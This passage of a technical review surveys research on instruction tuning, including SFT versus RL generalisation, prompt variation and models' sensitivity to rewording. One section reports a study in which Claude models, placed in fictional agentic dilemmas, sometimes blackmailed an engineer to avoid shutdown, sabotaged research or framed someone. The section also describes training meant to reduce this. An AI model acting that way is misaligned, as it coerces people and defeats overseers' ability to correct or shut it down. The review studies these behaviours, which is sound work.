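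In an invented example, the hand is a king, an eight, a six and an ace, which counts as 1. Under the training rule, the king is worth 10, so (10 + 8 + 6) × 1 = 24 is a solution. Under the new rule, the king is worth 13, so that solution no longer works, but (13 − 8 − 1) × 6 = 24 does. A model that has learned to read the rule needs only to do some harder arithmetic.

The other task was to follow written directions through a city. The model first learned to answer with compass directions, such as "northeast", and was then tested on answering with turns, such as "slightly right". Both tasks had a text version and a version with images.

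Chu and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some supervised fine-tuning, then continued with either more supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows the percentage of card games the models solved and of navigation steps they got right under the new rules.

| Task | Starting model | More supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
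|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

They concluded that supervised fine-tuning tends to make a model memorise its training data, while reinforcement learning teaches it rules that carry over. But reinforcement learning failed on the card game without prior supervised fine-tuning, because the base model wrote long digressions from which the checker could not extract an answer. It also failed to restore performance on the new rule when it started from a model with too much supervised fine-tuning. Its gain on the card game depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from the checker. With up to ten attempts per game, the score under the new rule rose by 6 points, but with one attempt it rose by only 0.5.

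The drop from 80.8% to 1.3% suggests that the model was giving the wrong kind of answer, rather than that it had lost skill. The written directions often gave both forms, as in "turn slightly right towards the northeast", and a model that had merely become bad at navigation would have been right more often by chance.

### A prompt that never varied

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested this suspicion on the same card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,981 Sokoban positions, each labeled with the correct move. The prompt always called the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right".

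Suppose the player stands directly below a box and the target is directly above the box. The correct answer in training is "up". In one test, the prompt states that 1 means up, 2 means down, 3 means left and 4 means right, so the correct answer is "1". The fine-tuned model still answers "up", which is the right move but not in the form the prompt specified.

To check that this was the cause, Lin and colleagues built a "fake environment" in which the prompt still asks for numbers but the game accepts only the old words. A model would fail here if it had lost the ability to play or if it followed the instruction. Qwen solved 93% of these puzzles, compared with 98% under the original prompt and none when the game actually required numbers.

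This happened because the list of moves was the same in every prompt. The list never helped predict which answer came next, so the training loss did not reward the model for using it. Fine-tuning removed an ability the models already had. Early in training, they usually gave numbers when the prompt asked for numbers, but this ability declined quickly.

Lin and colleagues remedied this by varying the prompt. For each training example, they drew four random words and stated which move each word stood for. They also tried replacing the bare answers with reasoning traces that end in the answer. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that Qwen solved. The last column is for a larger grid with two boxes instead of one.

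| Training | Original prompt | Numbers | Fake environment | Harder puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, fixed names | 98 | 0 | 93 | 19 |
| Answers, varied names | 91 | 89 | 0 | 9 |
| Reasoning traces, fixed names | 100 | 80 | 3 | 28 |
| Reasoning traces, varied names | 100 | 98 | 0 | 40 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 69 | 0 | 10 |

Training with varied names fixed the failure with numbers but did not help with harder puzzles. Reasoning traces helped with those, but on their own they fixed the naming problem less reliably. When the moves had arbitrary symbols (an asterisk for up, the letter M for right), the model trained on traces with fixed names solved 22% of puzzles, while the one trained on traces with varied names solved all of them.

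On the card game, the explanation fits Llama well. After training on bare answers with face cards counted as 10, it solved 71% of hands under that rule and none when face cards counted as 5. When the prompt gave their value as 5 but the game still counted them as 10, it solved 68%. Training with several face-card values raised the score on hands with face cards counted as 5 to 64%. It hardly helped under the rule Chu and colleagues had used, with values of 11, 12 and 13, where Llama scored 6%. That test requires new arithmetic as well as attention to the rule, because numbers above 10 had never occurred in training. Training on reasoning traces raised this score to 86%, and traces with varied values raised it to 89%.

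Lin and colleagues' claim that varied prompts resolve the failures Chu and colleagues reported is too strong for the card game. Qwen is a further exception. It solved only 1% of hands in the fake environment, so sticking to the old card values cannot explain why it did badly under new ones.

The comparison with reinforcement learning also needs care. The reasoning traces came from a Qwen3-8B that Lin and colleagues had first trained on each task with reinforcement learning, so the supervised models were imitating solutions found by reinforcement learning. Their reinforcement learning baseline was sometimes weak, solving just 43% of Sokoban puzzles with Llama under the original prompt. They also picked each model's best checkpoint by its average score on these same tests, which probably inflates the results in every row of the table.

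### Giving both methods the same amount of data

Reinforcement learning usually makes several attempts at each problem, whereas a supervised dataset often contains one solution to each. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, asked how much of the difference between the methods comes from the number of solutions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on twelve benchmarks outside mathematics, including science, planning and Chinese exam questions. The base model averaged 33.8, and reinforcement learning with eight attempts per problem raised this to 43.8.

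For the supervised models, they collected solutions from two sources, the model they had just trained with reinforcement learning and the larger Qwen3-14B.

| Supervised data | From the RL-trained model | From Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| One correct solution per problem | 38.7 | 34.9 |
| As many correct and incorrect solutions as RL used | 43.7 | 36.7 |

Most of the improvement came from correct solutions. Training the supervised model on 39,623 of them, the number that reinforcement learning (RL) had produced, brought it to just below the RL-trained model. Adding 98,641 solutions with wrong final answers closed the remaining gap, possibly because many of them contain correct steps. Three passes over the correct solutions alone used nearly as much computation as one pass over the full set but gave worse results, so extra computation does not explain the gain.

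A model fine-tuned on a mixture of 90% solutions from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B scored 44.4. Hou and colleagues take this as evidence that supervised fine-tuning can generalise better than reinforcement learning. But the 0.6-point lead is about the size of its standard error, and they trained only one model of each kind, so it is safer to conclude that the two methods tied. Supervised fine-tuning also relied on reinforcement learning for this result, since the solutions that worked best came from the RL-trained model.

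Some of the original gap may come from answer format. After training on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, where guessing would give around 10%. A score so far below chance suggests that the scoring program could not find an answer in the expected form. The RL-trained model scored 45.7% on the same test. MMLU-Pro and a variant account for 6.3 points of the 8.9-point gap between the two models' averages.

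Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, suggest another difference in the data. In their view, reinforcement learning on models that process both images and text carries over better because it implicitly favours problems of medium difficulty. The version of reinforcement learning that Hou and colleagues used shows how this can happen. It weights each of a problem's eight attempts by

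$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}$$

where r_i is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two attempts are correct, each of them gets a weight of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are correct, or all eight are wrong, no attempt differs from the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. A supervised dataset has no such filter unless someone builds one.

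### Longer training and better solutions

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) used only supervised fine-tuning and varied the conditions. They trained base models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long reasoning traces written by Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-14B's score on IFEval, the test of verifiable constraints, was below the base model's after one pass through the data but above it after eight. The model was already much better at mathematics after one pass, so testing it only then would have suggested the familiar failure to generalise. Performance on code and science also tended to dip before recovering.

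The kind of data mattered as well. The table gives Qwen3-14B's final scores on competition mathematics (AIME 2024), programming (LiveCodeBench) and IFEval.

| Training data | Mathematics | Programming | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics with reasoning traces | 66.0 | 55.1 | 68.9 |
| The same without the traces | 17.0 | 40.3 | 71.7 |
| The same problems with human-written solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 52.8 |
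| An arithmetic game with reasoning traces | 41.7 | 43.8 | 61.3 |

The human-written solutions, which were short and often skipped steps, lowered all three scores. The arithmetic game, Countdown, is much like the card game that Chu and colleagues used. Training on its traces improved the model's programming, presumably by teaching it to try an approach, check it and backtrack, but made it slightly worse at following constraints. The benefits depended on the model. The smallest one trained, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or got worse, and InternLM2.5-20B's IFEval score fell from 51.1 to 46.9 after training on the mathematics traces.

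They found that, with the number of training steps fixed, eight passes over 2,500 examples beat one pass over 20,000 on most tests, including IFEval (63.4 to 59.8). This seems to conflict with the string experiments, but every example in both sets was a mathematics problem, so the larger set added hardly any new kinds of instruction. Long traces are also much harder to learn than a single move in Sokoban, which may be why longer training helped here but hurt in Sokoban.

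Unwanted habits also carried over. Training on the mathematics traces made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. After this training, Qwen3-14B's reasoning included a justification for complying, such as an educational purpose, in 67% of its responses to such requests, compared with 6% for the base model and 31% after training without traces.

Ren and colleagues also compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same problems, with the same number of updates. The supervised model did better on all five reasoning benchmarks, but results elsewhere were mixed. They do not claim a general advantage for supervised fine-tuning, because the supervised model learned from a larger model's solutions and the total computation differed. Together with the results of Hou and colleagues, this suggests that the claim that fine-tuning memorises and reinforcement learning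 generalises is true only of particular datasets.

### From toy tasks to open-ended requests

We can infer little about real instruction tuning from the thresholds in the string experiments, because those models started with no knowledge of language and had to learn from the examples what a rule was. A pretrained model can already follow many instructions, as the early answers in the Sokoban experiment show, so it may need far fewer examples. A series of rewrite rules can carry out any computation, which is why Zhang and colleagues argue that their task is very general, but a model that can apply such rules doesn't necessarily understand a request in ordinary English.

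The evidence that more variety helps is stronger. FLAN and Tk-Instruct also did better on new tasks when their training tasks were more varied, and *Only-IF* reports that greater variety improves code models and general assistants at a fixed dataset size.

The finding about fixed prompts probably transfers best beyond the puzzle, because it follows from the training loss. A normal instruction dataset varies the task, so a model is unlikely to ignore the request altogether, but other features may never vary. If every response is three paragraphs long, whatever the prompt says about length, training does not teach the model to follow a word limit. Such failures would be easy to miss on everyday requests, where the model's habitual response is usually close to what the instruction calls for.

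### Training Claude on ethical dilemmas

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar problem in a production model family. Anthropic, Claude's developer, had found that Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model is an agent with access to a company's email. It learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, and it can blackmail him. Two other tests offer chances to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime. The question here is whether a standard of conduct carries over, which is broader than whether a model obeys a stated rule.

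Kutasov and colleagues tried the most direct remedy, supervised fine-tuning on cases like the test. They generated about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resists such a temptation and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them, but its average rate of misbehaviour on the three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions in the system prompt, such as to think about transparency and social norms, and removed those instructions before training. These responses explained more fully why the model was declining. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%.

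This improvement did not extend to separate automated audits, which look for bad behaviour in a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those scenarios.

A second supervised dataset looked much less like the test. In its conversations, a user faces the dilemma and asks the model for advice, and the model has no tools and takes no action. Three million tokens of this advice data worked as well on the three tests as 85 million tokens of the test-like data. The model trained on the advice data also did better on an older version of the audit.

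The two datasets came from different procedures, so the experiment does not show that training data works better the less it resembles the test. The content of the responses evidently mattered a great deal too. In the last step of making the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no training.

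Kutasov and colleagues also improved the model's behaviour with other kinds of training. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, but the model learned from these as it does from pretraining text, without instruction-response pairs. During reinforcement learning, they added descriptions of tools to ordinary chat prompts. The tools were useless for the requests, but behaviour on the three tests improved faster when the prompts included them.

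## Tests that reword the instruction

Rewording an instruction is an easier test than setting a new task or a new rule. A model can pass it from habit alone, so a failure is more informative than a pass. If people read two wordings the same way but a model does the task under only one of them, its success depends on the instruction's wording, not just its meaning.

### Familiar and unfamiliar wordings

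Such failures are easiest to interpret when researchers know which wordings were in the training data. *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (Sun, Shaib and Wallace, 2023) therefore tested three model families whose training instructions are public: Flan-T5 (T5 tuned on the Flan Collection), Alpaca and T0. Thirty-six graduate students in natural language processing wrote 319 new instructions for tasks from MMLU and BIG-bench. The researchers compared these with instructions from each model's training data that suited the type of task, such as a general request to pick a category for a text. All the tasks were multiple-choice or classification, and the prompts in the main experiment contained no worked examples.

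The table gives accuracy averaged over MMLU and three groups of BIG-bench tasks.

| Model | Familiar instructions | New instructions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion parameters | 57.3 | 54.2 | 3.1 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | 61.4 | 59.2 | 2.2 |
| T0++, 11 billion | 52.6 | 49.8 | 2.8 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | 44.1 | 38.5 | 5.6 |
| Alpaca, 13 billion | 49.1 | 43.9 | 5.2 |

The losses varied widely between tasks. On MMLU no model lost more than 2.2 points, and T0++ gained slightly, but on classification with several categories the smaller Alpaca fell from 32.1% to 16.4%. Sun and colleagues suspect that the new MMLU instructions did little harm because they resembled the old ones. All 57 subjects share one format, so the students had written general instructions for answering questions. In Flan-T5's activations, the new MMLU instructions were closer to familiar ones than the new BIG-bench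 instructions were, which fits this explanation. Across individual instructions, though, distance predicted the loss only weakly (p = 0.08).

Scores also varied more across the new wordings. For the larger Flan-T5, the standard deviation between wordings was 2.1 points for familiar instructions and 5.2 for new ones. Familiarity may not explain all of this difference, because the familiar BIG-bench instructions were general templates, while the students wrote theirs for particular tasks.

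In a further experiment, on seven BIG-bench tasks, Sun and colleagues gave the larger Flan-T5 instructions from its training data that belonged to a completely different task with the same kind of answer. On average, the model did better with these wrong instructions than with correct ones it had never seen. This suggests that the model infers the task from the question and its options, and that the instruction mainly signals the form of the answer, as the experiments with stripped definitions suggested for other T5 models.

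Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison with Flan-T5 models from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, and the gap between familiar and new instructions did not generally shrink in larger models.

Worked examples help more reliably. When Sun and colleagues added one to the prompt, the gap narrowed slightly. Gu and colleagues found a much larger effect when they shuffled the words of each instruction given to a T5 model tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions. Without examples, shuffling reduced the model's accuracy on judging whether one sentence follows from another from 40.1% to 8.6%. With two examples in the prompt, accuracy fell only from 46.6% to 41.5%.

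### Instruction sensitivity before and after fine-tuning

These comparisons describe models that somebody had already tuned, so they don't show whether tuning made the models more or less dependent on wording. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, measured the same models before and after fine-tuning on one task. The measure, instruction sensitivity, is the standard deviation of a model's scores across K wordings of the same instruction:

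$$S = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(M_k - \bar{M}\right)^2}$$

Here M_k is the score with wording k and M̄ is the mean. Suppose a model scores 64, 72, 72 and 72 with four wordings. The mean is 70, the deviations are −6, 2, 2 and 2, and their squares add up to 48. Dividing by three gives 16, and the square root of that gives S = 4. A model that scored 50 with all four wordings would have a sensitivity of zero, even if it was guessing every time, so S is hard to interpret without the average score.

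In Choi's main task, models labeled a passage "Relevant" or "Irrelevant" depending on whether it answered a search query. They ranked 100 passages per query by how much more probable "Relevant" was than "Irrelevant", and a score from 0 to 1 measured the quality of the top ten. Choi fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen3 on 10,000 examples with the same instruction, then tested them with ten other wordings. A separate set of runs used a longer training instruction that defined relevance in detail. Qwen3's developers had already instruction-tuned the models before Choi fine-tuned them.

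| Model | Sensitivity before | After, short training instruction | After, long training instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.091 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.019 |

Sensitivity fell by 67% to 71% in the smallest model and by 54% to 57% in the next smallest. The smallest model's average score rose from 0.37 to at least 0.50, and the other's rose from 0.64 to at least 0.71. In the 8-billion-parameter model, neither change was statistically reliable, but the difference between the two training instructions was reliable. A third instruction, also longer than the first, gave almost the same difference. Gemma-2-9B showed a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. Mistral-7B showed no difference in that direction. Nobody knows yet which property of the longer instructions is responsible.

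Before this fine-tuning, the larger Qwen3 models were much less sensitive to wording than the smaller ones, whereas Flan-T5's gap between familiar and unfamiliar wordings had not closed with size. These findings are compatible because one concerns how much performance varies across wordings and the other how much it drops on unfamiliar ones. Qwen3 is also a newer family that went through several stages of training.

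Sensitivity may be lower after fine-tuning because the model has learned to ignore the instruction. In the Sokoban experiments, training with an unvarying prompt taught models to disregard the list of moves in it. Doing the same here would lower sensitivity, because all ten test wordings ask for the same judgment, and a model that disregarded them would score the same with each. Choi did not try an instruction that asks for something different, such as swapping the two labels. Such a test is needed to distinguish a model that understands every wording from one that no longer uses any of them.

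Choi's other task, judging whether a product matches a shopping query, gives some evidence that fine-tuning favours the training wording. The ten test wordings included those used in training. Training Qwen3-8B with one of these raised its accuracy on that wording from 64.8% to 70.3%, but raised its average on the other nine only from 65.7% to 66.8%. Training with a second wording raised accuracy by 3.1 points on that wording and by an average of 1.2 points on the other nine. But accuracy on the first wording rose by 4.0 points when the model was trained with the second, so familiarity explains only part of the first wording's 5.5-point gain.

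### Ten related prompts for each test case

Developers publish little about the data behind most released models, so outsiders usually cannot tell which wordings a model saw in training, or whether instruction tuning alone caused a failure. They can still test whether a model that scores well continues to do so when the instructions are reworded.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, varied the prompts in IFEval, which tests constraints that a program can check. They added nine related prompts for each of the original 541. Three rephrase the original, three add a harmless extra requirement, and three change the constraint or the task, for instance from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". A language model wrote the new prompts, and another filtered out faulty ones. In the extended test, IFEval++, a model passes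 a case only if its responses to all ten prompts meet the requirements.

GPT-5 scored 95.9% on the original test and 78.4% on the extended one, a relative drop of 18.3%, the smallest among 46 models. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 61.6% to 27.9%, and Qwen3-0.6B from 58.0% to 22.2%. The ranking also changed. Gemma-3-27B was 17th of the 26 open models on the original test and seventh on the extended one.

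Rewording accounts for only part of this. GPT-5 passed 90.4% of cases when tested on only the original prompts and their three rephrasings. It passed 86.5% when three prompts with extra requirements replaced the rephrasings, and 88.7% when three prompts with changed constraints or tasks replaced them. Dong and colleagues point out that the last two kinds of prompt can make the response harder to plan, as well as making the instruction harder to understand.

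The rule that all ten must pass also lowers scores by itself. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of success on each prompt and the chances were independent, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time. Its actual score is higher because its failures cluster in the same cases. A better comparison is with ten attempts at the same prompt, which Dong and colleagues ran for four models, with random sampling:

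| Model | Original prompt, once | Original prompt, ten times | Ten related prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.0 | 53.0 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2 | 67.0 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6 | 71.0 | 58.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 92.1 | 85.6 | 71.0 |

Repetition alone produced more than half of the total drop for the three Qwen models and less than a third for Llama. These shares probably overstate the effect of chance, because the models answered the related prompts without random sampling. Some dependence on the prompt therefore remains in every model, but much less than the total drops suggest.

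Reliability across prompts depends heavily on the type of constraint. Across six strong models, when the instruction asked for a title, 99.1% of single responses were correct and 96.0% of cases passed all ten prompts. When it asked for a response entirely in capital letters, the figures were 79.7% and 38.7%. Models seem to be unreliable across prompts mainly when the constraint is already difficult for them.

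### Ten ways to ask for an exact number of words

IFEval++ mixes several changes, but Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, changed only the sentence that states the constraint. Their test, WISE, has 100 short factual requests, each with a target of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Thirteen models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, answered every request three times with each wording, and a program counted the words in the whole output. The main results leave out two Gemini models, whose recorded answers averaged about three words or fewer whatever the target, possibly because the researchers' software saved them incorrectly.

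| Wording, with N for the number | Exact count |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Your answer should have no length other than N words. | 36.9% |
| Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words. | 34.0% |
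| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |
| Avoid an answer with a word count different from N. | 25.2% |
| Use no word count except N. | 18.7% |

Four of these figures (36.9%, 34.0%, 25.2% and 18.7%) come from a second run, in which the plain wording scored 49.2%, almost the same as in the first. When asked for exactly five words, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote "Jupiter is the largest planet." When told to avoid any number of words other than five, it wrote the same sentence with "here" added at the end, which made six words.

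Negative phrasing alone does not seem to explain the differences, since the wording in the top row of the table contains a double negative and scores as well as the plain request. Zhan and colleagues tested two longer positive wordings on nine of the models. The plain request scored 54.9%. "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words" scored 48.2%, and "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" scored 36.7%, close to the 33.8% for "Avoid using any number of words other than N". They conclude that length, the position of the number and sentence structure all contribute.

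The differences may simply depend on whether the wording contains the phrase "exactly N words". In each set of results, every wording with the phrase does better on average than every wording without it, though this doesn't hold for every model. The phrase is a very common way to state such a limit, so it probably appeared often in the models' training data. This would be the same advantage of familiar wording that Sun and colleagues found in Flan-T5. The phrase could also be the clearest one, and nobody designed the wordings to separate these two explanations.

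However, unclear meaning cannot fully explain the models' lower scores on reworded instructions. Five people who judged what the instructions required agreed every time that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" meant exactly N, as they did for the plain request. The models still scored 12 points lower on the reworded version.

These results may not show the models at their best, because Zhan and colleagues switched off GPT-5.5's reasoning and capped outputs at 120 tokens. The cap left ample room for a twelve-word answer but little for drafting one and counting its words, and any visible draft would have added to the word count anyway. A model that could reason first would probably count better, and its score might also depend less on the instruction's wording.

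Rewording the instruction also changes how models rank. With "Use no word count except N", Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 80.7% to 24.0% and from first place to fifth. Across all models, 24.1% of pairs swapped order. With "Avoid using any number of words other than N", Opus hardly changed, at 78.3%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 53.7% to 4.0% and from sixth place to last. A benchmark with one fixed wording per constraint therefore partly measures how well each model handles that wording.

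The effect also appeared when six models had to use a given keyword exactly once. Success fell from 77.4% with a positive wording to 44.3% with an "avoid" wording. The models usually failed by leaving the keyword out altogether, as if the instruction had prohibited it. GPT-4o mini dropped from 70.3% to 9.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved slightly, to 91.0%. When the target was 8 to 12 words instead of an exact number, which left more room for error, the "avoid" wording lowered the six models' success only from 89.4% to 80.6%.

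### Sensitive models or strict scoring

Some researchers think that models handle rewording well and that flawed scoring makes them appear not to. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each. The templates differed in wording and in details such as whether the options were labelled with letters or numbers. On multiple-choice tests, researchers often take the option label with the highest probability as the model's answer. If a template leads the model to start with a phrase such as "The correct answer is", the label probabilities may all be tiny and their order may mean little.

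When Hua and colleagues scored Gemma-2-9B this way on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When they let the model write its answer and had another language model judge whether it matched the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. Rankings of the four open models also became much more consistent across templates, with the average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics, where the scoring program could recognise equivalent expressions, the program and the judge gave equally stable results.

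This is strong evidence that bad scoring can create the appearance of sensitivity. Sun and colleagues also compared the probabilities of the options, which casts some doubt on the results for Flan-T5 and Alpaca. They report that this method usually gave the same accuracy as exact match, but exact match is strict about format, so the agreement does not rule out the problem. Alpaca's collapse on classification in particular may be partly an artefact of the scoring.

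Choi found that the scoring method matters even when the model answers in the required format. On the shopping task, Qwen3-8B produced one of the two permitted labels 99.8% of the time. When Choi scored the labels the model wrote, fine-tuning seemed to raise its sensitivity from 0.012 to 0.014 or 0.017, depending on the training instruction. When Choi compared the labels' probabilities instead, sensitivity went from 0.014 to 0.012 or stayed at 0.014. Comparing probabilities gave the more stable result, the reverse of what Hua and colleagues saw. But the differences are tiny, and Choi tested statistical reliability only on the passage-ranking task.

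Scoring cannot explain the results on word counts, because the program counted words the same way for every wording, and a six-word answer to a request for five words is plainly wrong. But program checks can be too strict in other ways. Zhan and colleagues also asked six models for output in JSON, a structured data format, with no other text. The "avoid" wording did best, at 20.6% against 13.1% for the positive wording. However, two Claude models scored zero with every wording, and nearly all the failures were outputs that the program could not parse. The models may have wrapped correct JSON in code block markers, in which case the test would be weak evidence of whether they understood the request.

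Hua and colleagues' own data also show that individual answers can change with the template while the average barely moves, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. People checked the responses to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates, using one model per benchmark. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all incorrect. For the other 27%, whether the model was right depended on the template, even though it answered without random sampling. On the hardest science questions, only 52% stayed the same. The average therefore doesn't show how much the wording can matter to a user who asks a single question.

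The two sets of results may differ because the researchers reworded different things. Hua and colleagues changed the text around a question, but the question still made the task clear. In WISE, the reworded sentence was the only statement of the requirement. The wording of an instruction seems to matter most when nothing else in the prompt gives the same information, which would also explain why worked examples protected Gu and colleagues' model so well.

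### Training against rewording

Sun and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, which is to train on paraphrases. They had GPT-4 paraphrase the instructions of about a thousand examples each from the Alpaca and Flan data. Fine-tuning all the weights on these examples made both models worse.

Their own method keeps the model's weights fixed and trains only a soft prompt, a few artificial tokens at the start of the input whose numerical values training can adjust. It also adds a penalty to the loss when two wordings of the same instruction lead to different predictions. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two probability distributions p and q over the next token is

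$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{w} p(w) \log \frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. If one wording gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2, and a paraphrase gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.8 × log(1.6) + 0.2 × log(0.4), or about 0.19. Ordinary training on paraphrases rewards the right answer under each wording separately, whereas the divergence penalty directly discourages disagreement between wordings.

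The table gives accuracy on the BIG-bench tasks with new instructions.

| Further training | Flan-T5, 3 billion | Alpaca, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 42.9 |
| All weights, on paraphrases | 42.3 | 42.1 |
| All weights, with the KL penalty | 43.1 | 42.8 |
| Soft prompt only | 52.1 | 43.0 |
| Soft prompt with the KL penalty | 53.7 | 46.6 |

Only the combination of soft prompt and penalty substantially narrowed the gap between familiar and new instructions, from 4.2 to 2.2 points for Flan-T5 and from 4.7 to 1.3 for Alpaca. Fine-tuning all of Flan-T5's weights lowered its score on familiar instructions as well, from 56.1 to 48.2, probably because training on a thousand examples damaged abilities it had learned from its much larger original dataset.

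*Contrastive Instruction Tuning* (2024) applies the same idea to the model's activations, training them to be similar for inputs whose instructions mean the same thing. It reports better results on PromptBench, which tests instructions altered at the level of characters, words, sentences and meaning. The training used only paraphrases, so it did not include some of these types of alteration.

Varying the prompt during ordinary fine-tuning worked on the Sokoban puzzles, and Choi cites PAFT, which does the same for language tasks. Choi also cites SELF-GUIDE, a method that has a model generate its own training data for a task. It reportedly made models less sensitive to prompt format.

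Dong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on new variations of the IFEval prompts, with answers from Llama-3.3-70B that had passed the checks. The model's score on IFEval++ rose from 34.8% to above 45% within about 200 steps. Training on Alpaca's data for as long lowered the score slightly. The gain is probably close to the largest that such training could produce, because the training and test prompts came from the same 541 originals and the researchers removed only exact duplicates.

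### Extra work at the time of use

Users of a finished model can also try to compensate for its sensitivity to rewording. On IFEval++, a system prompt telling the model to follow instructions brought no improvement, and giving it a persona sometimes made it worse, by up to 8.2%.

Predicting which prompts will fail would make it possible to reword them first. Dong and colleagues tried three predictors on Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and measured how often each ranked a prompt that the model followed above one that it didn't, where 50% is chance. Asking the model how confident it was gave 55% and 52% for the two models. The predictability of the prompt's text gave 50% and 53%, so prompts that read more like the training data were no more likely to succeed. This counts against a simple version of the familiarity explanation, though the prompts differed in their tasks and constraints as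 well as their wording. A small classifier trained on the model's activations at the end of the prompt reached 76% with both models. The activations therefore contain some sign of failure before the model writes anything, but 76% is too low to rely on.

More reasoning before the answer usually helps. GPT-5-mini gained the most, and in its reasoning it worked out what the user wanted before responding. But Qwen3-32B became less reliable with a larger reasoning budget.

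Sampling several responses and selecting a good one had the largest effect. If each response independently has an 80% chance of meeting the constraint, the chance that single responses to ten prompts all meet it is about 11%. With three responses per prompt, the chance that at least one meets it is 99.2% for each prompt and about 92% for all ten prompts. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-4B with three samples per prompt scored higher than the 71.0% that Llama-3.3-70B achieved with one, and the gains levelled off at around twelve samples.

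The experiment assumed a perfect selector, since it counted a prompt as solved whenever any sample passed the test's own check. A developer can write such a check for a word limit in a few lines of code. But if the request is to sound less formal, a person or a model has to judge the samples, and a language model's judgments may also depend on how its instructions are worded.

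## Tests with unfamiliar constraints and reversed tasks

Rewording an instruction leaves the task itself familiar. Researchers can make the test harder by asking for something that probably never appeared in the training data, such as a reply in which every fifth word is French. They can also ask for the opposite of what a prompt normally calls for, such as a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question.

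### IFEval and its 25 constraint types

IFEval, published in 2023, is the most popular test of whether models follow instructions to the letter. Each of its 541 prompts asks for a piece of writing and adds one to three constraints, drawn from 25 types, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning a keyword at least three times. A short Python function for each type checks the response, so nobody has to read it. For example, a prompt might ask for a description of a rain jacket in at least 300 words and without commas. One function would count the words and another would search for commas, but neither would check whether the text describes a jacket.

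High scores on IFEval are weak evidence that a model can follow other constraints. By mid-2025, many leading models scored above 80%, some with as few as 2 billion parameters. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 types of constraint. Developers often generate training data for following such constraints, and the Nemotron-4 340B developers reported building theirs from IFEval's own list. A model trained thousands of times to avoid commas can pass that check and still be unable to follow an unfamiliar constraint.

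### IFBench

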